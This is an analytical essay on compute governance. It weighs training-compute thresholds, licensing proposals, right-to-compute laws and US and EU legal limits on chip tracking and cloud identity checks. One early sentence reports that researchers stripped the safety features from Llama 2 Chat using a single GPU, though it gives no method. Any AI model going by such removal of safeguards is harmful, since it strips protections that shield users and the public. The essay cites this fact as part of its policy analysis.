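How far the first step holds depends on how many computers a task needs. The table shows how long four sets of hardware would take to do the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. The assumed speeds are 40% of peak for chips in one building and 10% of peak for home graphics cards linked over the internet.

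| Hardware | Operations per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One GeForce RTX 4090 at home | 6.6 × 10¹³ | About 9,600 years |
| University cluster of 256 H100s | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | About 6 years |
| 10,000 RTX 4090s in volunteers' homes | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 4 years |
| Data centre with 100,000 H100s | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | About 6 days |

A rule about very large training runs can safely ignore a single gaming card. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, imagine a family that needs special approval to run its home server. They also mention SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and the card in the table would need about 48,000 years to perform that many operations. Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill was aimed at the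 largest developers, but they object to the precedent because a later law could lower the threshold.

People can still use a gaming card in ways that worry governments, since running or adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe researchers who used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. To prevent this by controlling computers, officials would have to know what people run at home. Doctorow is right about this case, and Sastry and colleagues agree that compute rules can't reliably prevent it.

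The university cluster is a harder case. Its 256 H100s have a total of about 4 million TPP, a third of the processing performance that BIS's remote access rule counts as significant. But a specialised model can need much less computing than a chatbot. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, and the cluster could do 10²³ in under 12 days. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, because such models might help someone design a biological weapon. Applying the lower threshold requires knowing whether the cluster is working on proteins or galaxies. A regulator could ask the university to declare this, but checking the declaration would mean looking at the work.

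Volunteers who pool their home computers come closest to proving the first step. None of them owns more than one or two graphics cards, so a per-owner limit would not cover the project. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training technically infeasible. By that November, the start-up Prime Intellect had trained a ten-billion-parameter model over the internet with contributors on three continents. However, the contributors used data-centre chips, and the training used only about a three-hundredth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

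The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that replacing AI chips with many small ones is uneconomic, because slow connections and limited memory waste most of their computing power. That would deter a company, but it may not deter volunteers who donate idle cards. They would need about 240,000 gaming cards to match a firm with 10,000 H100s, which could train a GPT-4 in 58 days. Volunteers have lent hundreds of thousands of GPUs to protein simulations, but that work splits into independent pieces, whereas computers training one model have to keep exchanging results. If a government worried about such a project could find its organisers, it would do better to regulate them than to monitor volunteers' homes.

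The first step fails for the 100,000-chip data centre. Its owner is a large company, its power supply is hard to hide, and officials can find it without monitoring anyone's laptop. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Doctorow's point still applies inside the building, though. Officials can use size to limit whose computers they oversee, but they can't use it to identify which program is running. If the law forbids one kind of program there, someone has to check the other programs too, including those of tenants who have nothing to do with AI.

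Size also becomes a poorer guide over time. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years:

10,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 41 chips

A government could leave its threshold alone and accept that more people can build such a model, or keep lowering the threshold until it covers university departments. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the Princeton computer scientists' newsletter AI as Normal Technology, concludes that licensing would gain a few years at most. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still need enormous clusters, so a few companies will remain at the front and a high threshold will continue to cover them. That is a good answer if the danger comes from the newest abilities, but it doesn't help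 if older ones are already dangerous enough.

### Reporting, inspection and permission

The second step leaves out some milder choices. A government can require companies to report large training runs without giving anyone the power to stop them, as the 2023 order did. It can also wait for harm and punish whoever caused it, which is roughly what Howard wants. An American start-up that rents 10,000 chips in Texas has to give its provider a name and a payment method but doesn't need government approval, while a Chinese-owned company that wants a large cluster abroad may need a licence under the remote access rule.

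Some advocates do want the general system of permission that libertarians oppose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips that stop after a set number of operations, chips that need a renewed licence to keep working, and hardware that could shut down large clusters automatically. It mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling, half of what GPT-4 took, and would let regulators change the figure quickly. Campaigners and independent researchers wrote the paper, and no government has adopted it, but a sponsor of the Chip Security Act also wants operating licences.

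### What open-source developers could lose

Requiring a licence to compute would be especially hard on open-source projects, which may have no company to hold the licence and no employee to do the paperwork. EleutherAI, for example, began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, and within two years it had released a 20-billion-parameter model trained on borrowed GPUs.

Suppose ten people build a model together under screen names and one of them rents the chips. A customer check would require only the renter to identify herself, and only to the cloud provider. A licence to train the model would probably also make her legally answerable for code written by people she has never met. Many volunteers would refuse that liability, and the project might have to find a company willing to accept it.

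Developers also depend on cheap rentals at short notice. Eight H100s for a weekend cost

8 × 48 hours × $2 = $768

which a student might pay to adapt a published model to Welsh medical records. If approval took five working days, she would miss the weekend, and a provider might decide that a $768 order wasn't worth the paperwork. The remote access rule mostly avoids this problem because its threshold is so much higher, but the 2024 proposal would have brought identity checks to foreign students.

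Collaboration across borders is the most immediate concern. The remote access rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a loose group of volunteers has none. But if a project used a 1,000-chip cluster in Singapore and several of its contributors worked for a company in Beijing, the data centre's operator would have to decide whether it was indirectly supplying that company. It might well exclude the company's employees to be safe. Other Chinese contributors could easily be excluded too, even though nationality would not be the legal reason for excluding the employees.

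Howard's strongest point is that a licence requiring developers to keep control of their models would amount to a ban on open release. Developers who have published the weights can't watch for misuse or block a customer, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. This is a serious objection to licensing models, but it has much less force against chip tracking and customer verification, which don't restrict what anyone publishes.

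### Right-to-compute laws

American supporters of this freedom have tried to write it into state law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact such a law, the *Right to Compute Act*. Under the act, any government limit on people's freedom "to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

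That wording comes from strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law that limits a fundamental right. The government has to show that its aim is vital and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it, whereas most business regulation needs only a plausible reason. *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), by the trade group NetChoice, uses the term "strict scrutiny" for a similar bill.

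The Act defines computational resources as almost anything that helps to process information, from hardware and algorithms to sensors and cryptography, "digital, analog, existing, or some other form". It names four compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
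- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings

The list is open-ended, so the state could argue for others, such as public safety. The Act also does not change patent or copyright law. It requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The original version was tougher, and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

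The right could be much narrower than it looks, depending on how one clause is read. The Act's operative sentence refers to restrictions on computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the clause describes all such restrictions, the state must justify every one of them. If it limits the Act to restrictions that infringe those rights, a citizen must first prove that a restriction violates her property or speech rights, and the Act then gives her little that she didn't already have. The legislature's stated findings support the broader reading because they apply the test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing.

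The Act also protects much better against licensing than against monitoring. Requiring a state licence to run a GPU would clearly restrict its use, but a location check probably would not, because the owner could compute exactly as before. A customer check falls somewhere in between. The Act covers any "condition" or "permit" that restricts normal use, so a person turned away for refusing to identify herself could argue that it applied. The state would answer that anyone who gave a name could still rent the chips. The question could arise in practice, because SB 1047 would have made the operators of large clusters in California identify customers who bought enough compute to train the biggest models.

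A state right to compute is no defence against a federal rule. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Montana's Act binds only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal laws. If Congress required location checks or operating licences for chips in Montana, owners there would have to comply. Montana could refuse to let its officials help, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't order states to run federal programmes. That would make little difference, because BIS has its own agents and relies mainly on companies to do the checks.

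No second state seems to have enacted such a law by mid-2026, although the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group, offers legislators a template. The preamble of ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* closely matches Montana's. New Hampshire came closest to passing a law. Its House rejected a constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026, according to Cornerstone's *CACR6* (2026). The House then passed an ordinary bill in March, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that the bill did not become law. An amendment would have been stronger, since a legislature can repeal or override its own statutes.

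The bill's sponsor, Keith Ammon, compared the logic gates from which computers are built to the alphabet, as Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reports. The government can't ban letters, so he thinks it should need a compelling reason to ban any combination of gates. (Courts have given computer code some constitutional protection as speech, which is a separate matter.)

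The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would apply much the same test as Montana's to state agencies and local governments, and it expressly mentions developing and deploying computing tools as well as using them. A committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina legislators have introduced a similar bill, and one in Idaho failed in committee.

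Most states have been moving the other way on data centres. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 28 data-centre laws enacted by 1 July, many of which give states more control over the buildings and their power use. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the right-to-compute bills appeared at a convenient time for large companies, which were racing to build. The criticism is fair to the extent that the bills' wording protects a corporation's 100,000 chips as well as a student's laptop. Montana's list of compelling interests includes nuisances from data centres but doesn't mention electricity prices.

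### Licences for other dangerous things

The most obvious reply to the libertarians is that governments already license property that can harm many people. Owning the equipment does not give anyone the right to keep anthrax or fly an airliner. American laboratories must register before they can hold the most dangerous germs and toxins, and few scientists think this has ended free research.

Computing differs from anthrax because nearly all its uses are harmless and many involve reading, writing or research. A licence for computing would therefore give officials influence over far more of life than a licence for anthrax does. The comparison works better for a very large data centre, which already needs planning permission and a connection to the power grid. A licence would differ from these existing approvals because it would depend on what the computers are doing.

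Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. Howard's plan to regulate uses is weakest against such harms, because punishing someone who has started a pandemic won't undo it. However, the biological models most likely to cause harm on this scale may need little computing, so a licence for giant clusters could miss them. The case for requiring permission is therefore strongest where the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, which is also where the libertarian warning about inspecting everyone's work is strongest.

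### Private power and public power

The third step, that requiring permission gives power to whoever grants it, is the least disputed. Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, accept it and cite both Howard and Thierer. They warn that companies could capture the regulator for their own ends, and that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent and has led to poor economic decisions. The concession is more notable because their lead author worked at the time for OpenAI, which has itself proposed licences for the most powerful models and might gain if they kept out smaller rivals.

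But without regulation, private companies still hold power over compute. Only a few can afford 100,000 chips, and they all depend on even fewer suppliers. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud providers don't seem to have used this position for political ends but might in future, much as social media companies already decide what people may post. A cloud provider can refuse an open-source developer for almost any commercial reason. Montana's Act restrains only governments, so it would not help that developer or free a neocloud from Nvidia's tracking requirement.

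The fourth step requires public power to be worse than private power, but whether it is depends on what the government is allowed to do. A regulator that could refuse any computation would have more control over ordinary people than any cloud company has now, because people couldn't switch to a competitor. An agency that knew only who owned the largest clusters would have far less control, and its knowledge might help the public hold those owners to account. Howard's argument is persuasive against the regulator but doesn't show that the agency is a threat.

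Sastry and colleagues propose limits meant to keep governments closer to the second model. They would exclude consumer-scale computing and chips not used for AI, use privacy-protecting technology, write safeguards into statute where possible and review the thresholds at least once a year. They argue that no individual, university laboratory or start-up would reach 10²⁶ operations, and put the cost of doing so at $100 million or more in 2024. They were right about individuals but too confident about start-ups, some of which have since raised billions.

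Their paper also describes much more intrusive tools, including remote enforcement through hardware and a system in which several parties must approve a large training run. Its authors disagree about which of these, if any, would be desirable. The yearly review could either exempt chips that anyone can now buy or extend the rules to smaller clusters because new methods have made them more capable.

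## What constitutional and data-protection law allows

A state right to compute cannot block a federal rule, so anyone challenging chip tracking or customer verification in an American court would have to rely on older law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so officials usually need a warrant, which a judge issues after seeing evidence of a likely crime. The First Amendment protects speech. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute, limits what providers may tell the government about their customers, and it would probably protect cloud users more than either amendment. European law protects the records of more people, but it is surprisingly permissive about identity checks.

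### Bank records

Cloud customer verification copies the identity checks that banks must carry out, and American courts settled most of the constitutional questions about bank records in the 1970s. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury made banks record their customers' identities, copy cheques above $100 and report cash transactions above $10,000. A bank, several depositors, a bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the rules by six votes to three.

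The Court reasoned that requiring a bank to keep records is not a search, because officials still need "existing legal process" to see them. That process can be a subpoena, a formal demand for documents that often doesn't require a judge's approval. Because the bank was a party to the transactions it recorded, the Court also rejected the challengers' argument that a bank ordered to keep records acts as the government's agent and seizes its customers' papers.

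The justices did not decide whether a customer could object to a cash report, because none of the depositors had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000. The ACLU feared that investigators would learn its members' names from its bank records, but the justices called its complaint premature because nobody had yet asked for those records. The government would have lost if Justices Powell and Blackmun had both changed sides. They voted with the majority, but Powell, joined by Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions".

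*United States v. Miller* (1976) ruled out most of the arguments customers might still have made. Federal agents investigating untaxed whiskey subpoenaed Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from two banks, and Miller said the subpoenas were defective. The Court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because he had voluntarily revealed the information to the banks. According to the official summary reproduced by Tax Notes, it made no difference that the law required the banks to keep the records. In 1979 the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

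Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a business. A cloud provider's file with a customer's name, address, card number and owners looks much like the bank records in *United States v. Miller*.

### Phone locations

The Supreme Court began to narrow the doctrine in 2018 with *Carpenter v. United States*. After a series of robberies around Detroit, police obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from one carrier and two days from another, 12,898 location points in all, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018). They had a court order, but it required less evidence than a warrant. The Court ruled five to four that they had needed a warrant, because phone companies collect an exhaustive record of where people go, and nobody who needs a phone can really choose not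 to produce it. The Court called its decision narrow. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), says it did not address other business records that might reveal a location, or techniques used for foreign affairs and national security.

The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. With no suspect, the police got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its users' location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. The first search found 19 devices. Google gave the police longer location histories for nine of them, and then three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

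The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three, reasoning that even a search that finds very little is still a search, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. But the justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid, which matters because it searched many people's records to find one suspect. EFF notes that in 2024 another federal appeals court had ruled that the Constitution "categorically prohibited" geofence warrants.

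Justice Kagan wrote for only five of the six justices, as WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. She considers how revealing a record is and whether the user truly "shared" it with the company. She also stresses that users treat their Location History as their own, like the emails, documents and photographs they store on Google's servers. Justice Gorsuch would ask instead whether the data is the user's property. He thought Chatrie's records were his property because Chatrie could edit, export or delete them and Google had promised to keep others out.

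### A chip, a customer and a usage log

These rulings offer little protection against the tracking of data-centre chips. The Court protected phone location records because a phone follows its owner into homes, clinics and political offices, whereas a chip in a data centre stays in place and usually belongs to a company. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court held that environmental regulators did not conduct a search when they photographed a 2,000-acre chemical plant from the air. A timed signal that places a chip within a few hundred kilometres reveals far less than those photographs did.

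Tracking a chip in someone's home, however, could count as a search. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether, and the Court held that monitoring it inside a house was a search because it revealed what was there and when. That reasoning could cover a log of when a home machine was online, if someone linked the log to the owner's address. An inspector who wanted to see the machine would need the owner's consent or a warrant, as the Court ruled for housing inspections in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967).

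A customer's identity almost certainly has no Fourth Amendment protection once she has given it to a provider. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy points out that banks and phone companies were also indispensable in the 1970s and that people didn't freely choose to share their data with them either, which weakens the Court's reasoning. Gorsuch made a similar objection. A future Court might abandon *Miller*, but the majority in *Chatrie* repeated the distinction between location histories and bank records, so a lower court would probably have to follow that distinction.

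The case for protecting the login records in the 2024 proposal is slightly stronger, because a list of IP addresses and times shows roughly where someone has been. But an IP address often identifies only a city, and in *United States v. Hood* (2019) a federal appeals court held that *Carpenter* did not protect such records.

Usage logs have a weaker claim to legal protection than their content might suggest. A provider counts chip-hours for its own billing, and few customers would think of the count as a personal journal. Fallon (2026), a lawyer writing on his firm's blog, mentions a Pennsylvania decision, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, which held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. A court that takes this view of search terms is unlikely to protect records of a GPU's power draw. *Chatrie* gives some reason to doubt that decision, since typing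 a search is also one of the ordinary things people do on a phone. But the Court's concern has been with people's private lives, and a log that shows when a company started training a model exposes a trade secret.

The workload itself is probably well protected. Code and data on a rented server resemble the documents and photographs that the majority in *Chatrie* called the user's own, and a customer who can edit, delete and restrict access to her files should also pass Gorsuch's property test. Officials would normally need a warrant to read them.

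### When officials want the register

A business that the law requires to keep records has some rights of its own. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court ruled five to four for hotel owners in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), because the city gave them no chance to have a neutral official review a demand before they had to comply.

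The remedy is modest, since the city could still make hotels keep the registers. Its attorney told the Los Angeles Times that the ruling "upholds the lion's share" of the law (*High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). An agency can demand the records with an administrative subpoena, which it issues itself, as long as the business can contest it before being punished. BIS already has subpoena powers under export control law. *Patel* also protects the hotel, but not a guest whose hotel cooperates willingly.

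Some businesses get less protection because the government has long regulated them closely. The Court named only four examples in *Patel*: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the decision as narrowing this exception. Cloud providers have no comparable history of inspection, so a rule that let BIS officers browse customer files at will would probably fail. The government would no doubt reply that advanced AI is more dangerous than car scrapyards, and a court might agree if the rule covered only the largest clusters.

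### The Stored Communications Act

Congress gave online customers some of the protection that *Miller* had denied to bank customers. The Stored Communications Act was part of a 1986 law on wiretaps and similar monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). It bars companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public from giving customer records to the government without the required legal process, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or a life-threatening emergency.

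The legal process officials need depends on the type of record. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and means of payment. Officials need a court order based on specific facts for most other records, which would probably include a detailed log of chip use. The Act therefore protects usage logs better than the Constitution does. In practice, officials need a warrant for the contents of files. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thinks login IP addresses may also require a court order, but that is doubtful because the Act lists temporarily assigned network addresses among the records a subpoena can obtain.

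The 2024 proposal's reports on foreign customers' AI training would have bypassed this process, because providers would have had to send them within 15 days without waiting for a subpoena or court order. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, compare the definitions and find that the services in the proposal match those in the Act very closely. They then argue in two steps:

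1. A regulation or an executive order cannot override a statute.
2. The emergency powers law behind the proposal is general and dates from the 1970s, so it does not displace a later, more specific Act of Congress.

Litt had been the top lawyer at the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, and Salgado had run Google's responses to law enforcement, so neither was an obvious opponent of government access. CDT and the Global Network Initiative objected on the same ground. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, and ten other associations more cautiously asked the department, which had not mentioned the conflict in its proposal, to clarify "if and how" the proposal fitted with the Act. They also asked it to consider the reporting duty separately from the identity checks.

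The argument looks strong, but no court has ruled on it because the proposal never became final. The department's best reply would probably have been that customers consented to the reports. A provider could have written the reports into its terms of service, and a court would then have had to decide whether customers really agree to something that every American provider requires. A company spending millions on compute would have had more difficulty than a blogger in claiming that it hadn't read the terms.

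The Act has large gaps, however. It doesn't stop a provider from collecting records, and CDT accepted that the proposal's record-keeping duties were lawful under it. It also allows providers to give customer records, other than the contents of files, to private companies. An American cloud provider could therefore send usage readings to Nvidia without breaking the Act. The Act probably wouldn't stop Nvidia from passing those readings to BIS either, because Nvidia isn't the company providing the customer's computing.

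A constitutional challenge to that arrangement might be more interesting. The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company that searches on the government's behalf. In 1974 the Court declined to treat banks as government agents because they are parties to their customers' transactions. That reason fits Nvidia less well, since it is not a party to a neocloud's dealings with its tenants. A challenger would still have to show that the government was behind the collection, and Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds abroad, many of which have no Fourth Amendment rights.

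### Source code as speech

Besides raising privacy objections, libertarians argue that requiring permission to compute restricts speech, and they usually cite two cases about encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The licensing rules, by then run by the agency now called BIS, also let officials refuse permission for almost any reason, without firm deadlines or proper court review. The ruling never became a binding precedent because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

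Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands. But the judges said the government may regulate what a program does for a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas.

Both men wanted to publish code, and a developer who posts a training program online is in much the same position. Renting 10,000 chips to run that program is different, and no court seems to have decided whether doing so is expression, conduct or commerce.

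If a court treated renting cloud computing as ordinary commerce, it would need only a plausible reason to uphold a rule about it. If it treated the rental as conduct with an expressive side, it would apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the rule must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression and burden speech no more than necessary. A rule requiring a chip count or a location check should pass easily.

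The argument for treating the use of computing power as expression is that speakers need equipment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. It objected partly to an exemption for the first $100,000 of paper and ink each year, which left only a few large papers paying. Compute thresholds could face a similar objection, because they exempt small users and may appear to single out a few large speakers. But a compute threshold also covers weather forecasting and oil exploration, so it would be hard to portray as a tax on the press.

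Courts would probably treat the cloud rental itself as commerce and look for signs that a rule targets particular ideas. The 2024 proposal's reporting duty was one such sign, because it depended partly on whether a model could help produce disinformation, which is a judgement about the content of its possible output. A rule based on chip numbers and foreign ownership is much safer from a constitutional challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States, even though 170 million Americans used it to communicate.

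### The right to speak anonymously

American courts take anonymous speech seriously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court threw out a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Ohio had required her name on the leaflets themselves. A cloud identity check reveals a blogger's identity only to the host, so *McIntyre* is a weaker precedent against such checks than it might seem.

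*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is closer. California made charities give the state attorney general confidential lists of their major donors in case investigators needed them. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state hardly ever used the lists to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court struck down the rule 6–3 because California had collected sensitive information from everyone for the sake of a few cases and hadn't seriously tried anything narrower.

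An American advocacy group could cite *Bonta* against a rule that sent every hosting customer's name to an agency. It would have more trouble challenging a rule that left the names with the host, since the Supreme Court found the ACLU's similar complaint about bank records premature in 1974. The Court has also become more accepting of online identity checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing pornographic websites, and treated the burden on adults as incidental to protecting children.

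### Customers outside the United States

Most of these constitutional rights do not protect the people the rules mainly concern. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), it held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if affiliated with American ones. Under that ruling, a Texas company's Singapore subsidiary could not rely on the First Amendment in Singapore, although the parent company could assert its own rights.

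Foreigners living in the United States are better protected. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston who rents eight chips has largely the same Fourth Amendment protection as her American classmates. The exiled Turkish journalist's protection is less certain if she is in Berlin and her server is in Virginia. The search would take place on American soil, but she has no other connection with the country, so under the reasoning in *Verdugo-Urquidez* she would probably lose a Fourth Amendment challenge.

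The Stored Communications Act gives foreign customers more protection. It is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which a federal appeals court applied in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), when an Indian company sought emails that an Indian citizen kept in a Microsoft account in the United States. The court held that the law protects "any person", including foreigners, and the company did not get the emails. CDT's objection to the training reports mattered so much partly because the Stored Communications Act was the main American law protecting foreign customers from routine disclosure.

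Americans can sometimes object on their own behalf when a rule keeps foreigners from reaching them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American member of an international open-source project might argue that excluding her foreign colleagues violates her right to hear from them. She would have a better chance if the rule stopped them from publishing than if it stopped them from renting a computing cluster.

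### European data protection

EU law has no equivalent of the US third-party doctrine, and people keep rights over their personal data after giving it to a business. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only what they need, to use it for a stated purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends. It also covers American companies that offer services to people in Europe. CDT told the Commerce Department that the proposed two-year retention period was inconsistent with these duties.

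The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for using someone's data only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A provider that checked passports in Munich because an American rule required it would need other grounds, such as its own legitimate interests weighed against the customer's. CCIA and its allies warned that compulsory identity files could also cause trouble for the current agreement that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier agreements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

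Chip tracking is mostly outside the GDPR, because the GDPR protects data about individuals and Nvidia's largest customers are mostly companies. A chip's serial number can become personal data if someone can link it to an individual, such as the owner of a workstation at home. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about IP addresses in *Breyer v. Germany* (2016).

### Europe's rulings on general retention

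The Court of Justice is strictest about laws that make companies store data on everyone in case the police need it later. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled an EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of all communications, though not their contents, for between six months and two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that member states could not impose such a duty in their own laws to fight crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022), it also rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for ten.

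Under this test, a restriction on privacy must have a clear basis in law, pursue a genuine public aim and be suited to achieving it. It must also be strictly necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and its harm must not be out of proportion to its benefit. American courts ask similar questions about speech but rarely about business records.

One ruling, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), deals directly with hosting. French law required hosting companies to keep data that could identify anyone who posted content, and the Court held that EU law forbids making these companies retain personal data generally and indiscriminately. States may still order companies to keep basic identity details for all users, because a name and address reveal little about how someone lives. They may also order general retention of IP addresses to fight serious crime, for no longer than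 strictly necessary. If there is a serious and present threat to national security, they may temporarily require companies to keep much more.

European courts have been fairly favourable to identity checks. Breyer also challenged a German law that requires people to register their names to buy prepaid SIM cards, and in 2020 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled against him by six votes to one. It considered the interference limited because the register recorded names, addresses and dates of birth but not calls. Ownership records need more care because in *WM and Sovim* (2022) the Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public, although the authorities could still use them.

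A European version of the 2024 proposal would therefore probably be lawful in part. It could require the host to record the Berlin journalist's name and address. Requiring the host to keep her login records for two years after she left would be much harder to defend, and a requirement to log what all customers did with their servers would almost certainly fail. If the aim were only to find large AI developers, the rule would also be hard to justify as strictly necessary, because regulators could use a compute threshold to find them without a file on her.

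### Which challenges would probably succeed

The table assumes that the person or company bringing the case has rights under the law in question. Most foreign customers do not have such rights under the US Constitution.

| Check | Challenge in the United States | Challenge in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check on a data-centre chip | Would probably fail | Would probably fail; usually no personal data |
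| Inspection of a chip in a private home | Would succeed without consent or a warrant | Would probably succeed without a judge's approval |
| Provider must record every customer's identity | Would probably fail | Would probably fail for names and addresses, succeed for long-term login records |
| Officials may search customer files on demand | Would probably succeed if the provider has no chance of review | Would probably succeed |
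| Provider must routinely report named customers to an agency | Would probably succeed under the Stored Communications Act, unless customers consent or Congress amends it | Depends on how many people it covers and how serious the threat is |
| Provider must keep detailed usage logs on everyone | Would probably fail, though officials need a court order to see them | Would probably succeed |
| Officials may inspect workloads | Would probably succeed without a warrant | Would probably succeed without a judge's approval |
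| Licence needed for very large training runs | Uncertain; stronger if approval depends on content | Uncertain; depends on proportionality |

Congress has previously decided that people deserve more privacy than the Constitution guarantees. Two years after *Miller*, with that ruling still in force, it passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally requires federal agencies to tell customers when they want their bank records and gives the customers a chance to object. Congress could decide to protect cloud records too.

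A rule can also be unlawful for reasons that have little to do with how much harm it does. The 2024 training reports would probably have broken the Stored Communications Act, but Congress could fix that with a short amendment, and customers would still lose just as much privacy. American constitutional law also treats the journalist in Berlin very differently from a colleague in Chicago, though both have the same reasons to fear exposure.

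Constitutional limits also don't usually apply to a company's own choices. Nvidia can demand more information from a neocloud than BIS could easily order an American provider to hand over. Companies can choose to hold less data, too. In July 2025, almost a year before the decision in *Chatrie*, Google moved users' Location History from its servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

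## Whether monitoring rules spread beyond their first purpose

American courts would probably uphold most of these checks, so many objectors focus on how later governments might use them. They predict mission creep, in which officials extend a power or a data collection beyond its original purpose. In their view, a rule that requires an AI cloud provider in Johor to prove where its chips are could eventually lead to one that requires a student in Ohio to apply for permission to use her own.

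The compute rules are too new to test this prediction directly. Older monitoring laws offer better evidence, and they have gone in both directions.

### Four ways a rule can spread

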